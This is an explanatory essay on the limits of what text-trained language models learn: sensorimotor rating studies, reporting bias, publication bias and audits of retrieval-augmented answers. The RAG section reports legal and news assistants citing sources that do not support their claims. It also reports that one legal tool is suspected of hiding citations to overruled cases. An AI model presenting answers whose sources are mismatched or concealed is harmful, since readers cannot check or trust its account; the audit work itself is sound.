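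The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times. The researchers had to change one instruction, because asking a model how much it experienced a word produced the reply that it had no body. The revised question asked how much human beings experience a word, so the test measures what a model can report about human experience.

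Xu and colleagues compared the averaged ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the model and the people put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table also draws on an earlier preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which gives more figures for the two OpenAI models.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
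|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness (valence) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement (arousal) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg action | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the preprint, GPT-3.5's median correlation was 0.64 on the non-sensorimotor scales and 0.35 on the sensory and motor scales. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57. The preprint classes ease of imagining as non-sensorimotor, but GPT-3.5 did very badly on it, probably because people judge how easy something is to imagine largely by whether they can picture it.

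People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. They tested each model on each scale and found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those sensory and motor comparisons, so neither text-only model matched people on any sense or any part of the body.

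Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4's largest gains over GPT-3.5 were on the scales that people's ratings link most closely to vision, and the strength of that link explained about 70 per cent of the variation in its gains. GPT-4 also improved on touch, which makes sense because people can see most of the things they touch. The link to vision explained only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

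Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute. That would work best if the models in each pair differed only in whether they were trained on images. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, many of them undisclosed, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of vision. Gemini was trained on images and still fell short of the human benchmark on every sensory scale. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed comparably to GPT-4. The low scores for the text-only models are solid evidence about those models, but the evidence that images made the difference is weaker.

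The models in the main comparison date from 2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by asking them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for agreement between groups of people. Larger models did better.

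They also asked models for the properties or situations that come to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The best correlation was 0.37, against a human ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better. The models listed too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. This gap may partly reflect how developers train assistants to respond. Either way, a model that can rate how emotional a word is when asked does not necessarily mention emotions unprompted.

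### How much sensory information word statistics hold

Low ratings from a model could mean that text lacks the information, or that the model fails to use it. Work on Mandarin Chinese helps separate these explanations. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 291 native speakers on the same six senses and five parts of the body. They trained a linear probe to predict these ratings from ordinary word embeddings computed from Chinese web pages and news. In each round, they trained the probe on nine-tenths of the words and used it to predict ratings for the rest.

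The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, from 0.78 for vision down to 0.39 for taste. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste and the probe predicted 3.0, while for vision they rated it 3.6 and the probe predicted 3.3. The correlation for taste is low partly because people rated more than 80 per cent of the words below 1 for taste, which leaves little variation to predict. Chen and colleagues also compared the predicted and rated distances between words across all 11 scales, and these correlated at 0.54.

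Chen's probe on simple Chinese embeddings reached 0.78 for vision, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 when asked about English words. The figures are not strictly comparable because the languages and raters differ, but the large gap suggests that text holds much more information about which things people see than GPT-3.5's answers reflected. The probe had an advantage, though, because it learned from thousands of human ratings how to turn embeddings into scores.

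### When text models and image models converge

Another approach compares text models with image models, without involving people. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each caption and its picture, they listed the other items that each model represented as most similar, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. If each list has ten items and three appear in both, the score is 0.3. Scores rose as models became more capable, although the highest was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues argued that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same underlying structure of the world.

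Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that an instruction can raise the similarity score between a text-trained model and an image model. They used Qwen3 models, trained only on text, and an image model trained without text. They averaged Qwen3's activations as it read a caption and wrote a continuation. When they told it to imagine seeing the scene, the nearest neighbours of each caption's average became more like the image model's and less like those of a model trained on sounds. Telling it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect.

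One caption was the name of a Southeast Asian fried-rice dish. Qwen3 normally wrote about the dish's origin, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard species and a cultural centre. With the visual instruction, Qwen3 described rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours became other foods. Adding ten random visual words to captions lowered the score, so the details have to suit the scene.

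The effect appears only as the model writes, which suggests that describing the dish simply brings into the activations what the model learned from text about how such dishes tend to look. The practical benefit was small. The visual instruction raised Qwen3's score from 64.78 to 67.14 on 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures, which it answered from captions written by another model.

### Where the link between word and scene forms

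In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a model a word becomes linked to a thing in view. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the input did not mark "book" in a note and "book" in speech as the same word.

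They then measured how much a matching note helps the model predict the spoken word:

gain = average of log [P(word | matching note) / P(word | other note)]

If the model gives spoken "book" a probability of 0.20 after a note that mentions a book and 0.05 after a note that mentions a toy, the gain is the natural log of the ratio, log 4, or about 1.39. Across 100 nouns, the gain became positive during training, and simple counts of words occurring together could not fully explain it. The link formed mainly in the middle layers, where certain components carry information from the note to the place where the model predicts the next word.

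The notes are still words that a transcriber chose, so this part of the experiment does not test a link to anything outside text. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the notes with an image model's output, which is a better test of symbol grounding in Harnad's sense. An older type of network that compresses everything it has read into one running state did not form the link.

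### Good routes from a wrong map

These results leave open whether a model's knowledge is coherent. To test this, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The models almost always gave legal turns and found valid routes for nearly all the journeys tested. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from the models' activations.

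The researchers then introduced detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with a different legal one. With detours at 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes fell to about two-thirds for a model trained on the shortest routes. The street map they reconstructed from that model's directions contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

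A wrong map can produce correct directions because ordinary journeys test only a small part of it. Suppose drivers normally reach an intersection from the south and turn right. A model can learn "after this approach, turn right" without learning that a driver arriving from the east is at the same intersection and has the same streets ahead. Its directions are right until a closure sends someone in from the east. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model allowed the same continuations after different routes to the same place, and found that it often did not.

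Models trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on the shortest routes, presumably because their training data included unusual approaches. Written directions are more like the shortest routes than the random journeys, since people seldom write down a bad way to get somewhere. A later study similarly found that a model could predict planetary orbits well while having learned the wrong underlying laws.

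### Checking a claim about what a model has learned

Four questions help in judging a report that a text-trained model "understands" space, colour or anything else:

- Did the researchers control for the probe? They should report its score on shuffled answers, and also its score on simple word statistics. If word statistics do nearly as well, the finding is mostly about text.
- Did they intervene? Changing the representation should change the output in the way the claim predicts, as it did in Othello.
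- Did they test unfamiliar cases? For geography, holding back a whole country is a harder test than holding back scattered towns, whose neighbours give away their position. For ratings, the model may have met the published answers. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved a model's scores.
- Was the model really text-only? Many current models have learned from images, and their makers don't always disclose enough to tell. Human feedback can also bring in knowledge from the senses, as Xu and colleagues point out, because the people who give it can see and touch the things they are judging.

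## Finding what people leave out of writing or get wrong in it

A model that learns from text picks up the gaps and mistakes of the people who wrote it. Many of these are predictable, so a user can look for them before relying on an answer. The user can catch most of the common ones by asking seven questions about the written record.

### Is it too obvious to mention?

People seldom write down what their readers already know. The philosopher Paul Grice described this habit as a maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The habit leads to reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) searched about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and found "murdered" 2.8 million times but "breathed" 0.7 million times.

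People also write more about what interests them. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and aeroplanes 83 times, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. The comparison is loose because people also wrote about crashes in other years and countries, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

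True sentences can together give a false impression. Suppose 95 per cent of sheep are white and 5 per cent are black, and writers mention the colour of 1 per cent of the white sheep they write about and 40 per cent of the black ones.

| For every 100 sheep in writing | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sheep | 95 | 5 |
| Sheep whose colour the writer mentions | 0.95 | 2 |
| Share of all colour mentions | 32% | 68% |

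A program that counted colour words would estimate that 68 per cent of sheep are black, although no writer made a mistake. Collecting more text of the same kind would not change that estimate. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) states more generally that a language model's probabilities match those of events in the world only if its training text consists entirely of faithful reports, in proportion to how often the events happen.

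The effect is easy to find in books. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours, then compared the ratings with text. In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour directly before the object's name in 5.6 per cent of mentions for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20 per cent for objects that can be any colour, such as cars. The small language models of the time matched the colours in text more closely than the colours people reported.

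### Do larger models or pictures fill the gap?

Larger models can mostly name an object's typical colour, even though people often leave it out of writing. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier colour test on GPT-3 and PaLM. Counting colour words in Google Books gives the right answer for 43.9 per cent of the objects with one typical colour. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3 per cent right and the largest PaLM model 80.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues could not determine how the models did this. The models may have remembered longer passages that state the usual colour, or learned that a sentence about "most bananas" calls for a different colour from a sentence about one banana.

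Paik and colleagues found that training on images as well as text reduced the colour problem without removing it. A photograph of a sheep shows its colour whatever the caption says, but people leave things out of captions too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied LAION, a collection of billions of web images with captions. They estimated that only 0.1 per cent of the captions describe where one visible thing is in relation to another, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent.

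They then tested OpenCLIP models, which learn from LAION to judge how well a caption fits a picture. The models trained on the English captions had to choose among four captions that differed only in a word or phrase such as "under" or "left of". They scored between 26 and 31 per cent, where guessing would give 25. On captions containing "not" they scored below chance, because they tended to ignore the word. Across 32 models, more parameters and more training data didn't improve scores on questions of space or time, and improved them very little on negation. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either.

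Asking people for the missing information helped. Kamath and colleagues had annotators describe 100 photographs under several sets of instructions. With the instructions from an older dataset, 2 in 100 captions contained a negation that fitted the picture, compared with 52 in 100 when the instructions asked for negations.

The commercial models in the study did much better. OpenAI's o1 chose the right spatial caption 98 per cent of the time and the right negation 65 per cent. These models are now about two years old and their makers have not disclosed their training data, so the study is better evidence about web captions than about what current models can do. Models still make some mistakes about colour. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) reports that vision-language models placed "banana" among the yellows, as people do, but "apple" at a particular blue.

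Everyday events are harder than colours. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, asked 330 people in the United States questions such as how likely it is that someone who thanks their boss means it. They put the same questions to models and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

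If a model and the people agree on 80 per cent of answers, and chance alone would produce 60 per cent agreement, κ is 0.5. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 on both kinds of event. It scored 0.43 on events meant to be typical and 0.51 on events meant to be unusual. Some of the disagreement may come from the human answers, each of which was the majority view of only three people. Even so, the result suggests that models that succeed with bananas do not succeed with everything people take for granted.

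### Can anyone put it into words?

Some knowledge is missing from text because the people who have it can't state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers in a curve. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Riders do this without knowing the rule, and nobody learns to ride by reading it.

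In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British scientists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had already described in print. None of the groups he studied succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. One reason, Collins later explained, was that the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, but the first builders did not know that this mattered. Scientists who copied a working laser's layout got a short wire without thinking about it, while others placed the parts where it was convenient and their lasers failed.

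Some knowledge is tacit only for a time. Once somebody noticed the wire, anyone could write down its length. Other knowledge stays hard to describe for longer. Xie and Alanwar report that people who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it, although the size of the effect depends on when they describe it.

If people need supervised practice to learn a task even though good manuals exist, as surgeons and welders do, the manuals probably leave out something important. A model trained on those manuals can still explain the procedure well, which makes the omission easy to overlook.

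### Who was there to write, and in which language?

An event may go unrecorded because nobody nearby writes for publication, or because local writers use a language that the collection barely covers. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) counted English-language news articles about conflict per recorded conflict event in 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. The count largely omits reporting in languages such as Burmese and Hausa. The true gap in English coverage may be wider, because the event records depend partly on news reports.

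Distance and familiarity affect news coverage even when the facts are available. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa needs about 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media.

Nemkova also asked two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict whether deaths in a conflict would rise sharply over the next 30 days. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, so it missed the five rises that occurred. Both models' predictions seem to have been based on the country's reputation rather than on conditions that month.

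Lack of text can't be the whole explanation, though. When Nemkova added recent event counts to the prompts, the models' predictions got worse for every group except the most-covered countries. A simple statistical model that was not given the country's identity did better overall, although it received more detailed figures on recent violence than the language models did.

Within a single subject, people also write more about some factors than others. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict who would believe or share false claims. The predictions depended heavily on people's attitudes and little on whom they talked to, a pattern that did not appear in the human answers. Choi and colleagues also examined training text, which suggested a possible link with how people write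 about misinformation, but they describe that part of their work as preliminary.

People with nothing to say on a subject rarely write about it, so text probably under-represents ignorance. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), Garzón, Baron and colleagues found that models simulating older Europeans from basic facts such as age and income gave too few wrong answers and too few "don't know" replies to questions about money. Some apparent gaps in the written record may instead come from the fine-tuning that turns models into assistants. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), Kang, Wright and colleagues compared models before and after this fine-tuning and found that the earlier versions were closer to the variety of real human conversation.

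### Would an instrument agree with what people report?

People write down estimates of things they are bad at estimating, such as how long they sleep. Diane Lauderdale and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Reported and Measured Sleep Duration*, asked 669 adults in Chicago how long they usually slept and had them wear a wrist recorder for several days. The recorders measured about six hours of sleep on average, and the adults' own estimates were 48 minutes longer. In the study's statistical model, people who slept five hours overestimated by 1.2 hours, and those who slept seven by 0.4 hours. The correlation between estimate and measurement was only 0.47.

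Much of the research behind the advice to sleep at least seven hours relied on people's own estimates of their sleep, so seven hours in that research may correspond to noticeably less on a wristband. A model that compares a wristband reading of six and a half hours directly with the recommended seven could tell someone they are short of sleep when they may be getting enough.

The gap for exercise is much wider. In *Physical Activity in U.S. Adults* (2011), Jared Tucker, Gregory Welk and Nicholas Beyler used a national survey from 2005 and 2006 in which 4,773 adults described their activity and 3,082 wore an accelerometer, a device that records movement. The share who met the government's guidelines was 62 per cent by self-report and 9.6 per cent by accelerometer.

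The accelerometer data are also open to doubt. Participants wore the device at the waist, where it registers little of the effort of cycling or lifting weights, and took it off to swim. The analysis counted only stretches of activity lasting about ten minutes or more, and its results depended on the threshold chosen for moderate exercise. People surely exaggerated, but the true share probably lies between the two figures. The wrist recorder probably errs in the other direction, because it can count lying still as sleep, so people may overestimate their sleep by even more than Lauderdale and colleagues found.

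Asking people about their own wishes raises a related problem, since what they say they want may not match what they choose.

### Could a disappointing result get into print?

Researchers are less likely to write up a study that found nothing, and journals are less likely to accept it. Readers of the published studies then see a biased selection, even if each article is accurate.

The clearest case involves antidepressants. Drug companies have to register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not they publish them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, the companies left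 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and published three in line with the FDA's judgement.

Someone reading the journals would therefore find that 48 of 51 trials, or 94 per cent, had positive results, while the share in the FDA's files was 51 per cent. A model trained on the journals has no better information than that reader. Questions about whether a treatment or policy works are worth checking against a trial registry or a regulator's review, where researchers have to declare a study before they know the result. A later study by Turner and colleagues found less distortion for newer antidepressants, though some remained.

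### Is a falsehood more popular than the truth?

Text also contains plain mistakes, and some are more common than their corrections. Gordon and Van Durme used a program called Knext to extract general claims from text. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The true claim was more common in this case. A reader can misjudge such claims by overlooking a denial ("it is not the case that...") or by taking fiction for fact.

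Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2021) tested language models on such falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for example about the effects of cracking your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

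That last result is the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found for colour, but the two are compatible because a better learner picks up more of what is in the text. Writing about bananas contains plenty of indirect evidence that they are yellow, which a better learner can use. When a myth is widespread, the text repeats the myth, so a better learner reproduces it more reliably.

*TruthfulQA* is now mainly of historical interest because its questions have been public for years and developers train assistants to avoid well-known myths. New falsehoods remain a problem. In August 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 per cent of responses, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. NewsGuard designed some of the prompts to elicit falsehoods, so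 ordinary users would probably see a lower rate. The chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, which they had done 31 per cent of the time in 2024. By then many of them were searching the web, so some of the errors came from pages they had retrieved rather than from training.

### Did a person write it?

Models now write part of the text that later models learn from. They tend to repeat the omissions of their own training data and can add new errors. Kamath and colleagues examined training data for LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model. GPT-4 had written much of that data. Counting words appeared in 12.4 per cent of the text, but an estimated 6 per cent contained a real count of something visible in the picture. In many of the other cases, GPT-4 had miscounted.

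Repeated copying also removes rare facts. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain side effect, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the side effect, in which case the successor cannot learn about it from them.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a small language model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. However, developers normally keep their human-written text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when trained on the original data plus the generated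 text.

For someone checking an answer, the more immediate problem is that twenty web pages giving the same figure may all derive from one model's guess. Style is an unreliable sign that a model wrote the text, because people have started to pick up the models' vocabulary. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which words that ChatGPT favours suddenly became more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. It is safer to trace a claim back to someone who observed or measured what it describes.

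### When readers can infer what is missing

Much of what people leave unsaid can still be inferred from what they write. Gordon and Van Durme, who documented the problem, also listed several ways to do this. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "The tree had no branches" would be a strange thing to write unless trees usually had branches. Gordon and Schubert used patterns like these to estimate how often people do ordinary things. For instance, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day.

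The sheep example shows what such an inference needs. A reader who knows how often writers mention each colour can correct the count:

true odds of black = odds in text × (mention rate for white / mention rate for black)

With the figures above, this is (2 / 0.95) × (0.01 / 0.40), or about 0.053, which is about 5 black sheep to 95 white. A reader who doesn't know the mention rates can't make the correction, because the same text would also appear if two-thirds of sheep were black and writers mentioned both colours equally often. The rates have to come from another source, such as captioned photographs, or from wording that shows the writer was surprised.

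People make this kind of correction in conversation. In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues showed people a remark that a friend had thanked her boss, sometimes followed by "she meant it". People usually mean their thanks, so a listener who hears those added words may conclude that this friend usually doesn't. Some models drew similar conclusions, mostly large ones that reasoned step by step before answering. Without information about which events are typical, a model has no basis for this inference.

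So the inference works best for stable, general facts that many people rely on when they write about something else. Colour is a good example because it carries over from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. By contrast, Kamath and colleagues point out that "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning one helps little with the other.

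Inferring what writing leaves out works less well when the missing evidence would have changed the conclusion. Statisticians can sometimes tell that trials are missing because the small published trials show suspiciously large effects, but they can only estimate what the missing ones found. Inference also can't recover particular facts that left no trace in writing. If no one reported an attack on a village, someone who knows how journalists choose stories may infer that such attacks happen, but not where or when this one did.

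## Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model use facts missing from its training data, such as last week's news or details in a firm's private files, if somebody has written them down where a program can find them. It also gives the reader a source to check. But a sentence with a cited source can still be wrong, and the source may not even support it.

### From question to cited answer

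Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a small language model to turn each chunk into an embedding. Splitting and embedding is still the most common setup, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Chunk size matters because an embedding of a whole book would blur many subjects together, while a very short chunk can leave out the sentence that qualifies it.

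When a question arrives, a second small model turns it into an embedding of the same length. The program scores each chunk by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score = d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + d₃q₃ + …

Here d is the chunk's embedding and q is the question's. The program keeps the k chunks with the highest scores and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For a question x and a chunk z:

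p(z | x) = exp(score of z) / sum of exp(score) over the k chunks

Take the traveller's question about whether the footbridge beside a station is open. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the question's embedding is (1, 2, 0) and k is 2, the program might get these results:

| Chunk | Embedding | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| This morning's closure notice | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | 4 | 0.73 |
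| Last year's walking guide | (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 0.27 |
| Menu of the station café | (0, 0.5, 3) | 1 | dropped |

In the original system, the model worked out an answer from each chunk separately, and the program combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the k chunks, and p(y | x, z) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given the question and chunk z. If the model assigns "closed" a probability of 0.9 given the notice and 0.1 given the guide, the total is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68.

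Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that computes the weighted sum separately for each token, so that one answer can combine several chunks. This can produce statements that no chunk contains. Suppose two equally weighted chunks read "closed Monday" and "open Friday", and the model copies each one word by word. The token-by-token version gives "closed Friday" a probability of 0.25, while the version that uses one chunk for the whole answer gives it zero.

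Retrieval improved accuracy on a standard set of factual questions. Lewis and colleagues' best system matched the reference answer 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for the best model that relied on its parameters alone, although that model was far larger.

Many systems add a reranker between search and answer. Because the search program computes embeddings for the question and the chunk separately, it can miss a mismatch between them, such as a closure notice that is about a footbridge at another station. A reranker processes the question and the chunk together and gives a more accurate score. This is slow, so programs use it only on a shortlist of search results.

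Many current assistants leave more of the search to the model. The model writes the search queries, chooses which results to open, reads whole pages and searches again if those pages don't help. Reading whole pages makes it less likely to miss an exception two paragraphs further down. But there are no longer any weights showing how much each page contributed to the answer, and the model may not search at all. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that their standard prompt did not get GPT-4 to use its search tool, so they had to tell it explicitly to search with Bing.

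Some organisations still limit the search to a fixed collection of their own documents. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European news organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from their articles. The team first used the fastest language model, but its answers left out details from the articles, so they switched to a slower and more capable one.

The last step is citation. Usually the program labels each passage, and the model writes the label after any sentence that draws on that passage. Some systems may instead write the answer first and then look for sources to attach. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, suspect that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a legal research tool, does this and withholds citations to cases that later courts have overruled. If so, claims based on overruled cases stay in the answer without citations, and readers can't easily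 check the claims that are most likely to be false.

### Whether the passage was found, supports the claim and is true

A user can check whether the system found the right passage, whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the sentence is true. A sentence can pass one of these checks and fail another. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning that doesn't support the claim.

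The opposite error is harder to notice. When the researchers asked another legal tool, Lexis+ AI, about abortion law, it gave the "undue burden" standard and cited a real case that no court had overturned. But that case was describing the standard from an older ruling, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022.

To measure how well a system finds the right passages, researchers need questions whose right passages they already know. Recall at k is the share of these questions for which a right passage appears among the top k results. If one appears in the top five for 80 of 100 questions, recall at 5 is 0.80. Nobody has a complete list of the right pages on the open web, so audits of chatbots often check only whether the cited page exists. Invented links used to be a serious problem. Wu and colleagues found that in early 2024, only 40 to 70 per cent of the links produced by models without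 web access worked. GPT-4 with search did not invent links.

To measure support, someone has to compare each claim with the text of its source. Wu and colleagues automated this for medical answers with a program called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page, and the model under test answers it with links. GPT-4 then splits the answer into single statements and compares each one with each linked page, so four statements and three pages require twelve comparisons. The program reports two figures:

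statement-level support = statements that at least one page supports / all statements

response-level support = answers with support for every statement / all answers

GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88 per cent of 284 pairs of statements and sources. On average, the doctors agreed with one another less often, so the automatic check seems good enough for comparing systems.

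Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence beyond the cited page. A lawyer has to know which ruling currently applies, and a fact-checker has to look up the latest official figure. A source also has to suit the purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that in health, this depends on the study's design, its date, the people it covered and the authority of the institution behind it. A trial in young men may fully support a sentence about a drug's benefits and still be a poor guide for a pregnant woman.

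### How often cited answers hold up

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup to evaluate seven models on 800 questions, checking 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

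These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. Slightly more than half of the answers had full support, whereas only 17 per cent would have if each answer contained five statements and each statement had an independent 70 per cent chance of support. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer. An unsupported statement may still be true, since the model may have drawn a correct fact from its training data and cited the wrong page.

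Magesh and colleagues also checked whether the answers were true. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Legal experts scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, as incomplete if the tool declined or gave no source, and as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

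| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. These results contradict sellers' advertising that such tools avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. The last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it should, because the tool searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and often gave no usable answer. If incomplete answers are left out, 46 per cent of the rest were hallucinated, compared with 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI.

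The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When the researchers asked it about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, it returned a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, presumably because the names were similar. Westlaw's tool more often found a relevant case but misread it, so a better search engine would help it less than Lexis+ AI. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's hallucinations, and in one answer the tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided.

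The companies have changed these tools since 2024, and the questions were deliberately hard, so the percentages are not current error rates. The ways the tools failed are more likely to last.

News answers show similar problems on a larger scale. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 per cent of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent).

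Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24 per cent, so the overall sourcing figure is a poor guide to a typical assistant. The sourcing category also includes answers with no source, as well as those with a wrong one. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the assistants for readers. But they did report improvement on the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in the first round to 37 per cent.

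These figures are more than a year old but still in use. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited them that July, along with a survey in which 10 per cent of people said they used chatbots for news.

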